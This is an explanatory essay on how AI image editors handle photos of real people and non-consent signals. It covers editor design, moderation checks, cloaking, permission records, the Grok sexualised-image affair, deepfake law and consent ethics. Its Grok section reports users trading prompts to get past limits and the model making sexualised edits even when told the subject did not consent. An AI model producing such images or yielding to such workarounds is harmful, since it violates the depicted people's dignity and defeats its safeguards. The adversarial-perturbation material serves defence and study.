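# How image and video models should respond to photos of real people and to signs that someone objects

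## What the model is shown and what it can do in reply

AI image editors take a photo and a written instruction and return a changed photo. Video models work in much the same way and can start from a single still. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) puts the output of that company's tools alone at more than 3 billion images a week. Some people upload photos of somebody else, who may object to the edit or may never hear about it. Developers have not agreed on how a model should respond. It could refuse, make the edit, return a deliberately ruined picture, or ask for proof that the person in the photo consented.

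Take an ordinary request. An office worker saves a colleague's portrait from a conference website, uploads it to an image editor and types "put her on a beach with a cocktail, it's for her leaving card". The office worker is the requester. The colleague is the depicted person, meaning the real, identifiable person in the image. The photographer, who took the portrait and holds the rights to it, is the image owner. (With a selfie, one person can fill all three roles.)

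These people can want different things. The colleague may love the card while the photographer, who makes a living from portraits, forbids any alteration. Or the photographer may have licensed the picture for every use, while the colleague, who doesn't drink, would hate the card. If the office worker had taken the portrait, they would hold the copyright but might still lack the colleague's agreement. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, points out that holding the copyright in an image file does not give the holder any right to use the likeness of the person shown. A likeness is any recognizable depiction of a real person, whether a camera, an editor or a generator produced it. The beach picture is therefore a likeness of the colleague, even though she was never there.

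### How an editor reuses a face from one photo

An older way to put a particular person into new pictures was to train on photos of that person, adjusting either the model itself or a small add-on to its weights (a LoRA). Current editors work without this extra training. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes one such editor, from Black Forest Labs, in enough detail to follow what happens to the colleague's portrait.

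First, an autoencoder compresses the uploaded portrait into a sequence of tokens, which are lists of numbers that each stand for a small patch of the image. The picture the system will generate has its own sequence of tokens, which start as random noise. The system joins the two sequences end to end and processes them together with the tokens of the written instruction. To distinguish the two pictures, it gives every image token three coordinates, which are (0, h, w) in the new picture and (1, h, w) in the portrait, where h and w locate the patch within its picture.

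The network then processes all the tokens at once. Its central operation is attention, in which each token takes in information from the other tokens, weighted by how relevant they are. The colleague's face carries over to the beach picture because the noisy tokens where it should appear can draw on the tokens of her face in the portrait. The network runs repeatedly, and each run moves the noisy tokens closer to a finished picture. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) calls these changing tokens the "canvas". The source photo and the instruction stay fixed, so the canvas can draw on them at every step. In the *VETO* tests, FLUX.2, a later Black Forest Labs editor, took 28 steps per picture. At the end, the autoencoder turns the canvas back into pixels.

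The network learns to do this from millions of examples that pair a target picture x with a source picture y and an instruction c. In training, the developers mix the target with random noise ε in some proportion t between 0 and 1:

z = (1 − t)x + tε

The network receives z, t, y and c, and has to predict ε − x, the direction from the picture to the noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise (t = 1) and follows the predicted direction backwards. The network ends up approximating p(x | y, c), the probability of a picture given a source photo and an instruction.

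Batifol and colleagues compare this to in-context learning in language models, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Their demonstration starts with one photo of a woman with an object covering part of her face. Following three short instructions, the model removes the object, places her in a selfie on the streets of Freiburg, and adds snow. She remains recognizable throughout, though the model can only guess at the part of her face that the object had covered.

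Some image-editing models, such as the one in *UniRef-Image-Edit* (2026), pass each reference image through both an autoencoder, which captures visual detail, and a vision-language model, which extracts the image's meaning. This design could in principle recognize a written notice in the photo as a notice, whereas an autoencoder alone would capture only how it looks.

Grebe and colleagues distinguish closed-frame edits, which change something within the existing scene (the colour of the colleague's jacket, say), from open-frame edits, which move a person from the photo into a new scene, as the leaving card does. In both kinds, the colleague's face produces the same tokens whether or not she agreed, and nothing else in the calculation represents her permission. A developer who wants her agreement to matter has to build that into the model through training or into the system around it. Training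 can set some limits, and Batifol and colleagues report safety training against non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Most publicly documented limits, though, are in the surrounding system.

### Where a commercial system can stop the request

The checks around an image model make up its moderation layer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for the model the company released in September 2026, describes these checks in order.

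Before anything reaches the image model, a language model checks the office worker's prompt against OpenAI's policies and refuses the request if it violates them. A request for a beach and a cocktail should pass.

The next step is an input check, in which a separate "safety reasoning model" that can read text and images examines the instruction and the uploaded portrait. OpenAI also analyses the two together, because an innocent photo and an innocent sentence can produce a harmful edit. For example, "Put her in handcuffs" could be harmless when the upload is a cartoon but harmful when it is a colleague's staff photo.

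If nothing has stopped the request yet, the image model makes the picture. The same safety model then checks the picture, and the requester sees it only if it passes. A little over 1% of OpenAI's deliberately difficult test prompts still resulted in a forbidden image being shown, but the filter gives the company several places to intervene.

A sign that somebody objects could count at more than one of these stages. A prompt check that reads only the user's text would miss a notice printed across the portrait, so the input check is the natural place to catch it. The output check could test whether the finished picture still shows a recognizable real person. But each check enforces whatever policy the company has written. OpenAI reports test results for areas including sexual content, hate, violence and political content, and places "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in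 a catch-all category. It reports no separate results for missing permission. A friendly beach picture of the colleague contains little that these checks would block, even if the colleague never agreed to it.

All of this also assumes that the request goes through the company's servers. Grebe and colleagues point out that anyone can run an open-weight editor, one whose weights are free to download, on their own machine without moderation. In that case, only the model's training and whatever is in the photo could stop the edit.

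### What the upload can tell the system

A non-consent signal is anything in the input that indicates that the colleague or the photographer objects. Possible signals differ considerably in who makes them and what they are evidence of, and some are not about consent at all.

A protection mark is a pattern that somebody places in an image to stop or discourage AI editing. A visible mark, such as a line of text across the portrait that forbids AI edits, works only if the system reads it and the developer has decided to honour it. Marks can also be invisible. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a family of methods that make editing models fail by adding changes too faint to notice. This is called image cloaking when the image owner does it without help from the model's maker. At its lightest setting, the *VETO* cloak shifts no colour value by more than 4 steps on a scale of 255. It is meant to scramble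 the attention between canvas and photo, so that the editor can no longer pick out the details of the face. The changes in *MIRAGE* are instead meant to trigger the moderation layer, so that the service blocks a photo it would otherwise have accepted.

A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels that a matching detector can read. OpenAI adds Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to the images its tools produce to show that they came from an AI system. Unlike an invisible protection mark, with which it is easily confused, this watermark isn't meant to prevent anything. A SynthID mark on a portrait of the colleague would be no evidence of her wishes.

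A provenance record is data attached to a file that states where the file came from and how it has changed. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes the record as a set of cryptographically signed manifests containing structured assertions, such as that a certain program edited the image. The signature ties the assertions together, and C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification bases trust on the signer's identity. These records do not amount to permission. C2PA (2026) clarified in January that its specification has no standard assertion about data mining or digital rights management, although other groups may add their own.

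CAWG's *Training and Data Mining Assertion*, a draft from the Creator Assertions Working Group, lets an owner label uses of a file as "allowed", "notAllowed" or "constrained". One of those uses, "ai_inference", covers feeding the file to an already trained model, as the office worker is doing. A provenance record can therefore carry an objection from the image owner, but it rarely does now. The news-technology body IPTC looked for this label in images from 502 publishers, and its *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* page listed only one publisher that used it, IPTC itself.

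A permission record addresses consent directly by showing who allowed which use of a likeness, for how long, and whether they have withdrawn permission. Ren wrote sample records for experiments. In one, the subject grants permission for "a speaker portrait in a printed conference program" from October 2026 to the end of September 2027. Variants record a refusal, a later withdrawal, or a grant for some other purpose only. The last variant matters for the leaving card because the colleague may well have signed something for the conference, but that permission would not cover a picture of them on a beach.

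Real permission records have begun to appear. Law firm Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) describes the Human Consent Standard, a voluntary scheme from the nonprofit RSL Media that lets anyone set AI use of their name, image or voice to "allowed", "allowed with terms" or "prohibited". The Next Web's *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (2026) reported the public launch of the registry that holds these choices. The setting applies to the person rather than to a single file, so the colleague needn't track down every photo of herself, but the editor has to identify her before it can look up her setting.

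The requester's own words can also be evidence. The requester may reveal that the person objects ("she hates having her picture taken, so make it funny") or say that the person consented. Ren's samples include a case with no record on file and the note "She told us verbally that it is fine," which the system cannot check from the prompt.

Sometimes the model is shown only a face, with no mark, record or remark to indicate whether the person objects. This is true of the leaving card as described, and it is probably the usual case. A face shows that a person is involved, but not whether she minds. How far a system should trust even the more explicit signals is a separate question.

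### Refuse, proceed, spoil or ask

If the editor refuses, the office worker gets no picture but may get a sentence explaining that the portrait carries a notice against AI editing. They know the edit was refused, and can pick another photo, talk to the colleague or try another service.

If the model proceeds, the user gets a picture of the colleague on the beach, holding a cocktail. The model could also do something between refusing and proceeding. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode whose training leads it to turn a request that would break policy into a safe one and then carry that out. OpenAI uses this for forbidden content. If a model did the same when permission was missing, it might return the beach and the cocktail with a woman who doesn't resemble anyone in particular.

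A spoiled edit is a deliberately useless or degraded output in place of the one requested. The office worker might receive a picture in which the face is smeared or a stranger is holding the drink. A developer could train a model to do this whenever it detects a protection mark. A cloak is meant to produce much the same result without the developer's involvement, and Grebe and colleagues count an edit as failed if, among other things, the person's identity is lost or visible flaws make the picture unusable. Unlike a refusal, a spoiled edit needn't come with an explanation, so the office worker may conclude either that somebody objected or that the editor works poorly.

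Asking means that the system holds the request until it has some evidence of permission. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes a light form of this in Sora, a video app that OpenAI closed in April 2026. Users who wanted to turn a photo of people into a video first had to attest that they had the rights to upload it and that the people in it consented. The form thus separated the image owner's rights from the depicted person's consent, though it took the requester's word for both. Sora also had a stricter arrangement called "characters". A person set up their own likeness, decided who could use it, could revoke access at any time, and could see every video that included it, even other people's drafts. For the leaving card, the light version would take the office worker one click, while the strict version would require the colleague's involvement and so spoil the surprise.

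Ren's experiments gave AI systems three of these options, called ALLOW, BLOCK and REQUEST_VERIFICATION, and left out the spoiled edit. Ren also names two errors. A false allow is a request that goes ahead without permission, and a false block is a request that the system stops although the person had permitted it. If the system demanded verification when the colleague had already signed a valid record for this card, that would count as a false block, just as an outright refusal would.

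## Where the sides agree: sexual images, children and the law

Developers and their critics nearly all agree that a model must refuse to make a sexual image of a real person who has not consented, and that it must refuse to make any sexual image of a child no matter who claims to have given permission. Hardly anybody worries about false blocks for these two kinds of request. In November 2026, two US states sued over Grok, the chatbot behind the best-known failure so far. Its developer replied that explicit images of real people made without their consent have "no place on X or in Grok", as Rankin (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*.

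The agreement has a lot to do with the kind of harm involved. Suppose the office worker had asked for a nude picture of the colleague instead of a beach scene. The picture would humiliate her even if everyone in the office knew it was fake, so a label reading "made with AI" would do little to reduce the harm. (On a fake video of a politician's speech, the label removes much of the harm.) Refusing also does little harm, since few people have a good reason to want a sexual picture of someone who doesn't want to be in one. With children, permission makes no difference. Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, notes that possessing an intimate image of anyone under 18 is a crime there, even if the image is artificial.

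Most of the adults in these pictures are women. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked pictures of celebrities and similar material. They found 50 members, of whom 46 were women, or about one in six of the women in the parliament. But that count includes members whose names came up only in leftover search results, some for pages that may never have held a fake picture. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were online at the time. Twenty-two appeared on "gateway" sites, which show a politician's portrait or biography alongside a link to a nudification tool (software that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude). A politician listed on such a site may not yet have a fake nude in circulation, but any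 visitor can follow the link to make one.

Many developers go further than the shared principle requires. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that most major AI companies designed their products not to make any sexualized images, to avoid making non-consensual ones. Developers then don't have to find out who consented. But adults who want erotic pictures of themselves are wrongly blocked, which these companies evidently consider an acceptable tradeoff.

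### The Grok affair

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, developed the chatbot Grok. xAI is now part of SpaceX and is called SpaceX Super Intelligence. People can use Grok on Musk's social network X or through a separate app and website. According to Virginia's lawsuit, the company gave all users image generation and editing in December 2025.

From then on, an X user needed only a photo and a few words to have Grok change a picture of a real person. Users had it undress people, mostly women but also some children, and put them in sexualized poses. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample of Grok's output. Even if the estimate is well off, the true number would still be very large for a few weeks.

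Virginia says that the company chose weak safeguards to win users. It cites Grok's published system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. In it, the developer told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that a person was underage. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, at a service with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. No court has yet ruled on Virginia's claims, but a court can check the wording of the system prompt.

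Governments reacted within days. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok. The company stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images, which Virginia said "simply made that generation profitable".

X announced broader curbs later in January. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, X blocked Grok from producing sexualised images in public posts and added further restrictions in unnamed jurisdictions "where such content is illegal". Ofcom welcomed the change, and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks. The European Commission said only that it would assess the measures, and on 26 January it announced an investigation of its own.

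Fewer of these images then appeared in public posts. But Virginia alleges that people could still make them in the standalone app and on the website, and that the company was slow to act when users openly traded prompts for getting round its limits. Reuters reporters also obtained sexualised edits from the chatbot after the announcement, in some cases after telling it that the person did not consent.

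Thirty-five US state attorneys general wrote to xAI asking how it would prevent non-consensual images of people "in bikinis, underwear, revealing clothing, or suggestive poses". California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January.

### Where the cases stand

Ofcom said on 3 February that the UK's Online Safety Act did not let it investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, though it could pursue X for hosting and spreading them. The act regulates services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. It covers a picture that Grok posts on X, where others can see it. If Grok makes the same picture in its own app for one person, without searching the web, the act applies only if the picture is pornographic, and then it requires only an age check.

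That investigation is still open. In February, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced an audit of Grok on X using accounts and devices that its own researchers controlled. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), records that in October the regulator set aside the part about children's access to pornography, after X fixed a fault in its age checks. The rest of the case mainly concerns X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom would have to make a provisional finding before imposing any penalty, and it has not reported one. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

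The European Commission had not decided its case by 3 December either. The case falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X had to assess it either way. If the Commission rejects that argument, a platform could leave a built-in image editor out of its risk assessment by treating the editor as a separate product.

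Data protection authorities have opened cases that deal more directly with the model's design. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office is investigating X and xAI, including whether Grok had safeguards against harmful edits of people's personal data. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, published in May 2026, describes an Irish inquiry into X under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Irish regulator is examining whether X had a lawful basis for processing people's data, built in protection from the design stage, and assessed the impact in advance.

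Virginia and Oregon each sued several Musk companies, including X, SpaceX and Grok's developer, under consumer protection law on 23 November 2026. Virginia's case is largely about the companies' public statements, particularly those in January that they had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. The state is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, any profits from the violations, and a court order against further ones. This approach may be an effective way to punish a broken promise, but it would be harder to use against a developer that had made no promises about safety.

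### What the law asks of the model's maker

Most statutes on sexual deepfakes apply to the person who makes or shares the image. In England and Wales, creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one, has been an offence since 6 February 2026. Bailie (2026) compared national laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* and found that many jurisdictions punish distribution and a smaller but growing number also punish creation. South Korea punishes both, with up to seven years in prison for creating such an image and up to three for possessing or watching one. Australian federal law punishes transmission with up to six years, or seven if the sender also made or altered the material.

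The US Take It Down Act, in force since May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act sets no rules for how image models are built or what they must refuse. It also doesn't cover everything in the Grok affair, because an intimate image under the act must show nudity or sexually explicit conduct, and many of the Grok pictures showed people in bikinis.

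Platforms have a growing list of duties. Shultz and colleagues note that the UK has also adopted a 48-hour removal rule, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned tech firms that they had weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading on their platforms. These rules apply after somebody has made the picture, and removal on request depends on the victim finding it first.

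The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now places a duty directly on the maker. It added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists banned practices, and they have applied since 2 December 2026. As quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the first covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or such a person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*.

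Makers of dedicated nudification apps may not offer them in the EU. General-purpose image editors can stay on the market, but *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that their providers must have adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. What counts as adequate is not yet settled. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

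*What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?* (Yokota, 2026) explains that the ban also requires the depicted person to agree freely, explicitly and specifically to the particular generation or edit. Having posted the original photo publicly does not count as consent, and calling the result fictional does not remove the need for consent. Similarly, in Ren's permission records, consent to one use does not carry over to another. The prohibition on manipulation excludes edits that neither expose more of the person's intimate parts nor change the nature of a sexual act already shown. Correcting the colours in an existing nude photograph, for example, should fall outside it.

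The UK has made it a crime to make or supply nudification tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces police guidance on the new offences, which are in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. A "purported" intimate image looks like an intimate image of a person but is not genuine. The offences don't depend on anyone sharing the resulting picture, so they fill part of the gap left by the Online Safety Act.

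These measures may not reach the worst tools. Large developers are the easiest to regulate, but they mostly refuse these requests already. A day after the EU ban began to apply, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge a law, but Shultz and colleagues had warned in October that most of the harm happens on small, often offshore sites. They want the ban to also cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, and they want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to share the responsibility.

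### What the law leaves open

If the beach picture for the leaving card shows the colleague in a summer dress, the EU ban, the Take It Down Act and the UK's intimate-image offences don't apply, because the picture contains no nudity and no sexual act. The answer is less certain for a bikini. The state attorneys general put bikinis on their list, but a bikini alone isn't enough for the Take It Down Act to apply, and in the EU much will depend on how the final guidelines interpret "intimate parts".

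Other new laws cover clothed pictures, but mostly to make sure viewers know where a picture came from. The main example is Article 50 of the AI Act. From 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems must add machine-readable marks to their output, and deployers, meaning those who use the systems professionally, must disclose deepfakes, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. For systems already on the market by then, Faisal reports a deadline of 2 December to start marking. For the leaving card, the editor's maker would have to mark the file as AI-generated, but nobody would have to ask the colleague. The Act's duties for deployers also do not bind a person who uses a system for purely private purposes.

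New York's rule on "synthetic performers" also concerns origin. Ren explains that since June 2026 the state has required advertisers to disclose digitally created humans, but the definition excludes anyone recognizable as a real person. An advertisement with an invented woman on a beach needs the disclosure, but the rule does not apply if the woman is recognizably the colleague, who would have to rely on other law to object.

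Denmark has considered something closer to a general right over one's likeness. In 2025 its government proposed amending the copyright act to let people act against realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice, sexual or not, with exceptions for satire and parody. The proposal concerned making such imitations available to the public, so the colleague would have had a claim if the beach picture went online, but a card that goes round one office might not count as public. The proposal also did not require an image editor to refuse the request.

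Data protection law is the least predictable part. The GDPR applies to a photo of an identifiable person whatever they are wearing, so the company that runs the editor needs a lawful basis to process the photo on its servers. Consent is only one of the six that Article 6 allows. A company can also argue that its legitimate interests outweigh those of the person in the photo, which is much easier to argue for a friendly beach picture than for a fake nude. The Irish inquiry began with sexualised images, so its outcome may be of little help in predicting how the law treats ordinary ones.

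On 2 December 2026 the UK opened an eight-week call for evidence on the abuse of women's and girls' images online, which addresses part of the gap. The Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) says that the images need not be intimate and that current law may not fully cover the newer harms. Its examples include AI-altered pictures of women shared with derogatory comments. But the inquiry is about images used to degrade, threaten or otherwise harm someone, so it leaves out cases like that of the office worker, who means to be kind.

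So the developer has to decide how to handle a clothed, friendly and openly artificial picture of a private person. None of the statutes above, except possibly data protection law, requires the editor to look for a notice printed across the portrait or check whether the colleague has recorded a refusal.

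## The case for refusing unless the depicted person has agreed

The strictest rule for the leaving card would have the editor refuse to make any new picture of the colleague until it has some evidence that she agreed, even if she has said nothing.

Several organisations called for something close to this in July 2026, after Meta released an image generator that could use the likeness of any adult with a public Instagram account who hadn't opted out. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, the talent agency CAA said that no third party should use anyone's likeness without "clear, documented consent". J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen objected that a person's face "has become raw material for someone else's AI experiment". SAG-AFTRA, the largest actors' union, advised its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. CAA and SAG-AFTRA represent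 people who earn a living from their faces, so they have a commercial reason to want control over likenesses. But CAA asked for the rule to cover everyone, and most of the argument for it has nothing to do with money:

1. People have a right to decide whether others make realistic pictures of them doing things they never did.
2. An AI edit takes that decision away from the person in the photo, even if the edit is friendly and everyone knows it is fake.
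3. The person isn't there when someone requests the edit, so their silence says nothing about what they want.
4. A picture made against someone's will is hard to take back, whereas a refusal can be reversed as soon as they agree.

Philosophers have written mostly about the first two claims, and they disagree about how far the right extends.

### Whose decision it is

In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, de Ruiter (2021) argues for a right to "digital self-representation". A deepfake is a realistic AI-made picture or recording of a real person, and de Ruiter observes that people mostly make one when that person is unable or unwilling to appear. For example, a malaria campaign used the technology to make David Beckham appear to speak nine languages, which he couldn't do himself. If the person is unwilling, the maker overrides their will for the maker's own ends and so treats them merely as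 a means, which Kant held to be wrong.

That could be said of many wrongs, so de Ruiter also has to explain what is special about a face. She draws on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people *are* bodies rather than *have* them, and on the ethics of face transplants, where surgeons and ethicists treat the face as the outward sign of a person's identity. Other people recognize us by our faces, and our sense of ourselves depends partly on how they respond. One woman whose face had appeared in a pornographic deepfake said she desperately wanted to say "That's not me!", a reaction that a fake picture of a less recognizable part of her body would be unlikely to provoke.

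De Ruiter's right lets people object to hyper-realistic fakes that show them in ways they would not want, but not dictate every way in which others represent them. De Ruiter accepts a deepfake made with consent, "or at least without their known, foreseeable, or probable disapproval", provided that it deceives nobody and the maker means no harm. The leaving card would pass this test if the office worker is right that the colleague will laugh. De Ruiter's argument therefore doesn't treat silence as a refusal, because the answer depends on what the colleague would say. The editor has no way to determine that.

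Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, starts from the difference between agreeing to an act and agreeing to a picture of it. A couple who have sex in a rented flat have not agreed to be filmed by a hidden camera. Benn argues that a picture can be "of us" either because it looks like us or because it was made from a photograph of us. The second remains true after retouching, so a person may have a claim even if nobody could recognize them in the picture. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, describe pornography that fuses parts of different women into one pliable figure, and on Benn's account each of those women could object.

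Older legal ideas don't fully describe this wrong. Defamation requires damage to a reputation, and Benn argues that a fake sexual image doesn't invade anyone's privacy in the usual sense, because it reveals nothing real. The problem is the lack of consent, which Benn thinks people must get before putting images of each other to certain uses. Pornography is the main one, but Benn also suggests advertisements, fake political speeches and illustrations for a story on obesity. Benn's argument doesn't obviously cover a beach picture made for a leaving card.

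### When nobody is fooled and nobody else sees it

Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, defends a broader right. The paper begins with a case from the philosopher Carl Öhman, in which someone uses a woman's public photos to make a pornographic deepfake of her, with technology that guarantees she can never find out and nobody else can see it. Öhman thinks most people would still call this wrong, and Kirkpatrick agrees, though without citing a survey. It is hard to say whom the deepfake harms, since the woman suffers no distress and her reputation is safe.

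Öhman used the case to pose what he called the "pervert's dilemma". If the secret deepfake is wrong, it is hard to see why a sexual fantasy about the same woman is not, yet most people tolerate such fantasies. He answered that deepfake pornography belongs to a wider system that degrades women. Kirkpatrick accepts that this explains much of what is bad about deepfake pornography in practice, but thinks a rich, straight, white man in the woman's position would be wronged too.

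Kirkpatrick's explanation is that people have an interest in making certain decisions themselves, whatever the outcome. A stranger who walks through your house while you are away wrongs you even if they touch nothing, because it was for you to decide who could come in. Following the philosopher David Owens, Kirkpatrick calls these "authority interests" and argues that we have one in our faces and voices now that software can use them to generate new performances. Unlike a fantasy, which stays inside someone's head, a deepfake is an object in the world that its maker has built from another person's features.

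A second example shows why an accurate deepfake can still wrong the person it depicts. Suppose you owe someone £50 and intend to pay, but they first steal your chequebook, forge your signature and cash a cheque for £50. They have taken only what you owed, but they have wronged you, because signing was your decision. Kirkpatrick says the same of a deepfake that shows something the person really did. Labelling it as fake doesn't remove the wrong, since admitting to a forgery doesn't make it acceptable. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, likewise reports that a growing body of scholarship locates the main harm of sexual deepfakes in making and circulating them without consent, rather than in deceiving viewers.

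If Kirkpatrick is right, the leaving card wrongs the colleague a little even if everyone at the party knows it is fake, and it would still wrong her if she had been on that beach last summer.

Kirkpatrick complains that de Ruiter can explain only what is wrong with *sharing* a deepfake. This is slightly unfair, because de Ruiter says that a pornographic deepfake wrongs its target even if only its maker sees it. But de Ruiter's explanation depends on how other people see us, and it is unclear how that could apply in that case.

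Kirkpatrick's broader right, by contrast, may rule out too much. People take a stranger's photo to the hairdresser, paint celebrities from photographs and draw politicians looking ridiculous, all without asking. Kirkpatrick replies that painters and cartoonists interpret a person through their own skill, whereas deepfake software processes the person's own features to simulate them.

This distinction is hard to maintain. If the office worker cut the colleague's face out of the conference programme and glued it onto a postcard of a beach, the collage would show her actual face rather than someone's interpretation of it, even though no algorithm was involved. If the editor turned her portrait into a crude cartoon, an algorithm would have processed her features, but the result would look much like the drawings Kirkpatrick permits.

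The problem is most serious for news and satire, because politicians rarely agree to being mocked. De Ruiter describes a 2018 video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump, until a split screen reveals the comedian Jordan Peele supplying the words. The video was meant to warn people about deepfakes, and a strict consent rule would have let Obama veto it. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's Joanne Jang explained that the company had not wanted to judge which people were "important enough" for special treatment, so it created an opt-out list. Supporters of refusal could, and probably should, make an exception for public figures in public matters, but somebody would then have to decide who qualifies, as OpenAI hoped to avoid doing. The exception would not apply to the colleague, who is clearly a private person.

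American law gives people some control over commercial uses of their likeness through the "right of publicity". Kirkpatrick cites a 1977 case in which the Supreme Court sided with a human cannonball whose act a broadcaster had filmed and wanted to show without his permission. But the Court gave partly economic reasons, saying that performers need an incentive to develop an act. The colleague loses no income from the beach picture, so the precedent gives her case only limited support.

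Kirkpatrick concedes that the argument reaches an "intuition stalemate" with people who see nothing wrong in a private deepfake. Two other philosophers, Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins, doubt that someone who makes deepfake pornography and never shares it does anything inherently wrong. If philosophers can't agree about secret pornography, they are unlikely to agree that a cheerful leaving card is a violation. The case for refusing the card must therefore rest largely on the colleague's absence and the consequences of guessing wrong.

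### The person who isn't in the room

The colleague may first hear about the picture at her leaving party. Until then, her silence can't count as agreement, because she doesn't know there is anything to object to. Silence can sometimes count as agreement when the person knows about the picture, as when somebody sees a camera pointed at them and keeps smiling.

*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) traces the modern idea of consent to medicine. Doctors long decided for their patients and told them little, but after the Nuremberg Code of the late 1940s, medical ethics came to require that patients understand what they are agreeing to and agree voluntarily. Where a company relies on consent under the GDPR, the law requires "a clear affirmative act". Letting a conference put your portrait on its website is not an affirmative act of agreeing to beach pictures. Benn also gives little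 weight to clicking "accept" on a website's terms, since few people can know what they are agreeing to or can realistically refuse.

An opt-out is a poor substitute for agreement, because the colleague would have to know that the editor exists and find the right setting before anyone uploads her portrait. Meta didn't notify people when somebody generated a picture of them. OpenAI first let celebrities opt out of appearing in its Sora 2 videos, then moved to an opt-in after a flood of inappropriate content, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston*. Opting out is unlikely to work for an office worker's colleague if it worked badly for people with agents and lawyers.

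The dead cannot object, so De Ruiter would ask their next of kin, who usually know best what the person would have wanted. Salvador Dalí left no surviving relatives, so his foundation authorised the deepfake that greets visitors to a museum in Florida. Robin Williams left his own instructions in his will, which bars commercial use of his voice and image for 25 years after his death.

OpenAI initially took a looser approach. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami law review article, notes that Sora still allowed videos of dead celebrities after the company had tightened its rules for living people. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. making monkey noises during his "I have a dream" speech. In October 2025 King's estate complained and OpenAI paused depictions of him. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025), the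 company acknowledged "strong free speech interests" but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control their likenesses. PC Gamer's *OpenAI stops itself from generating 'disrespectful' Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes* pointed out that many dead people have no well-funded estate to complain for them.

Refusing by default would protect those people too. But the rule, taken literally, would also stop anyone from animating a portrait of a woman who died in 1850 and left no traceable family. It needs a cut-off at some number of years after death, and any number will be somewhat arbitrary. Family photos are an easier case, because the person who wants to restore a photo of a late grandfather is often his next of kin.

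If an editor needed agreement from all twelve colleagues in a team picture just to brighten it, nobody would edit team pictures. A better rule would require agreement only from people whom the edit shows doing something new. Brightening the picture would then need no one's permission, and moving one woman from the back row to a beach would need only hers. This fits Kirkpatrick's theory, which is mainly about making people appear to perform actions they never chose. The rule would also allow most edits to family photos, such as fixing the colours or removing a rubbish bin. A parent could consent to more ambitious edits of a young child. Benn accepts parental consent for medical treatment but never for sexual images.

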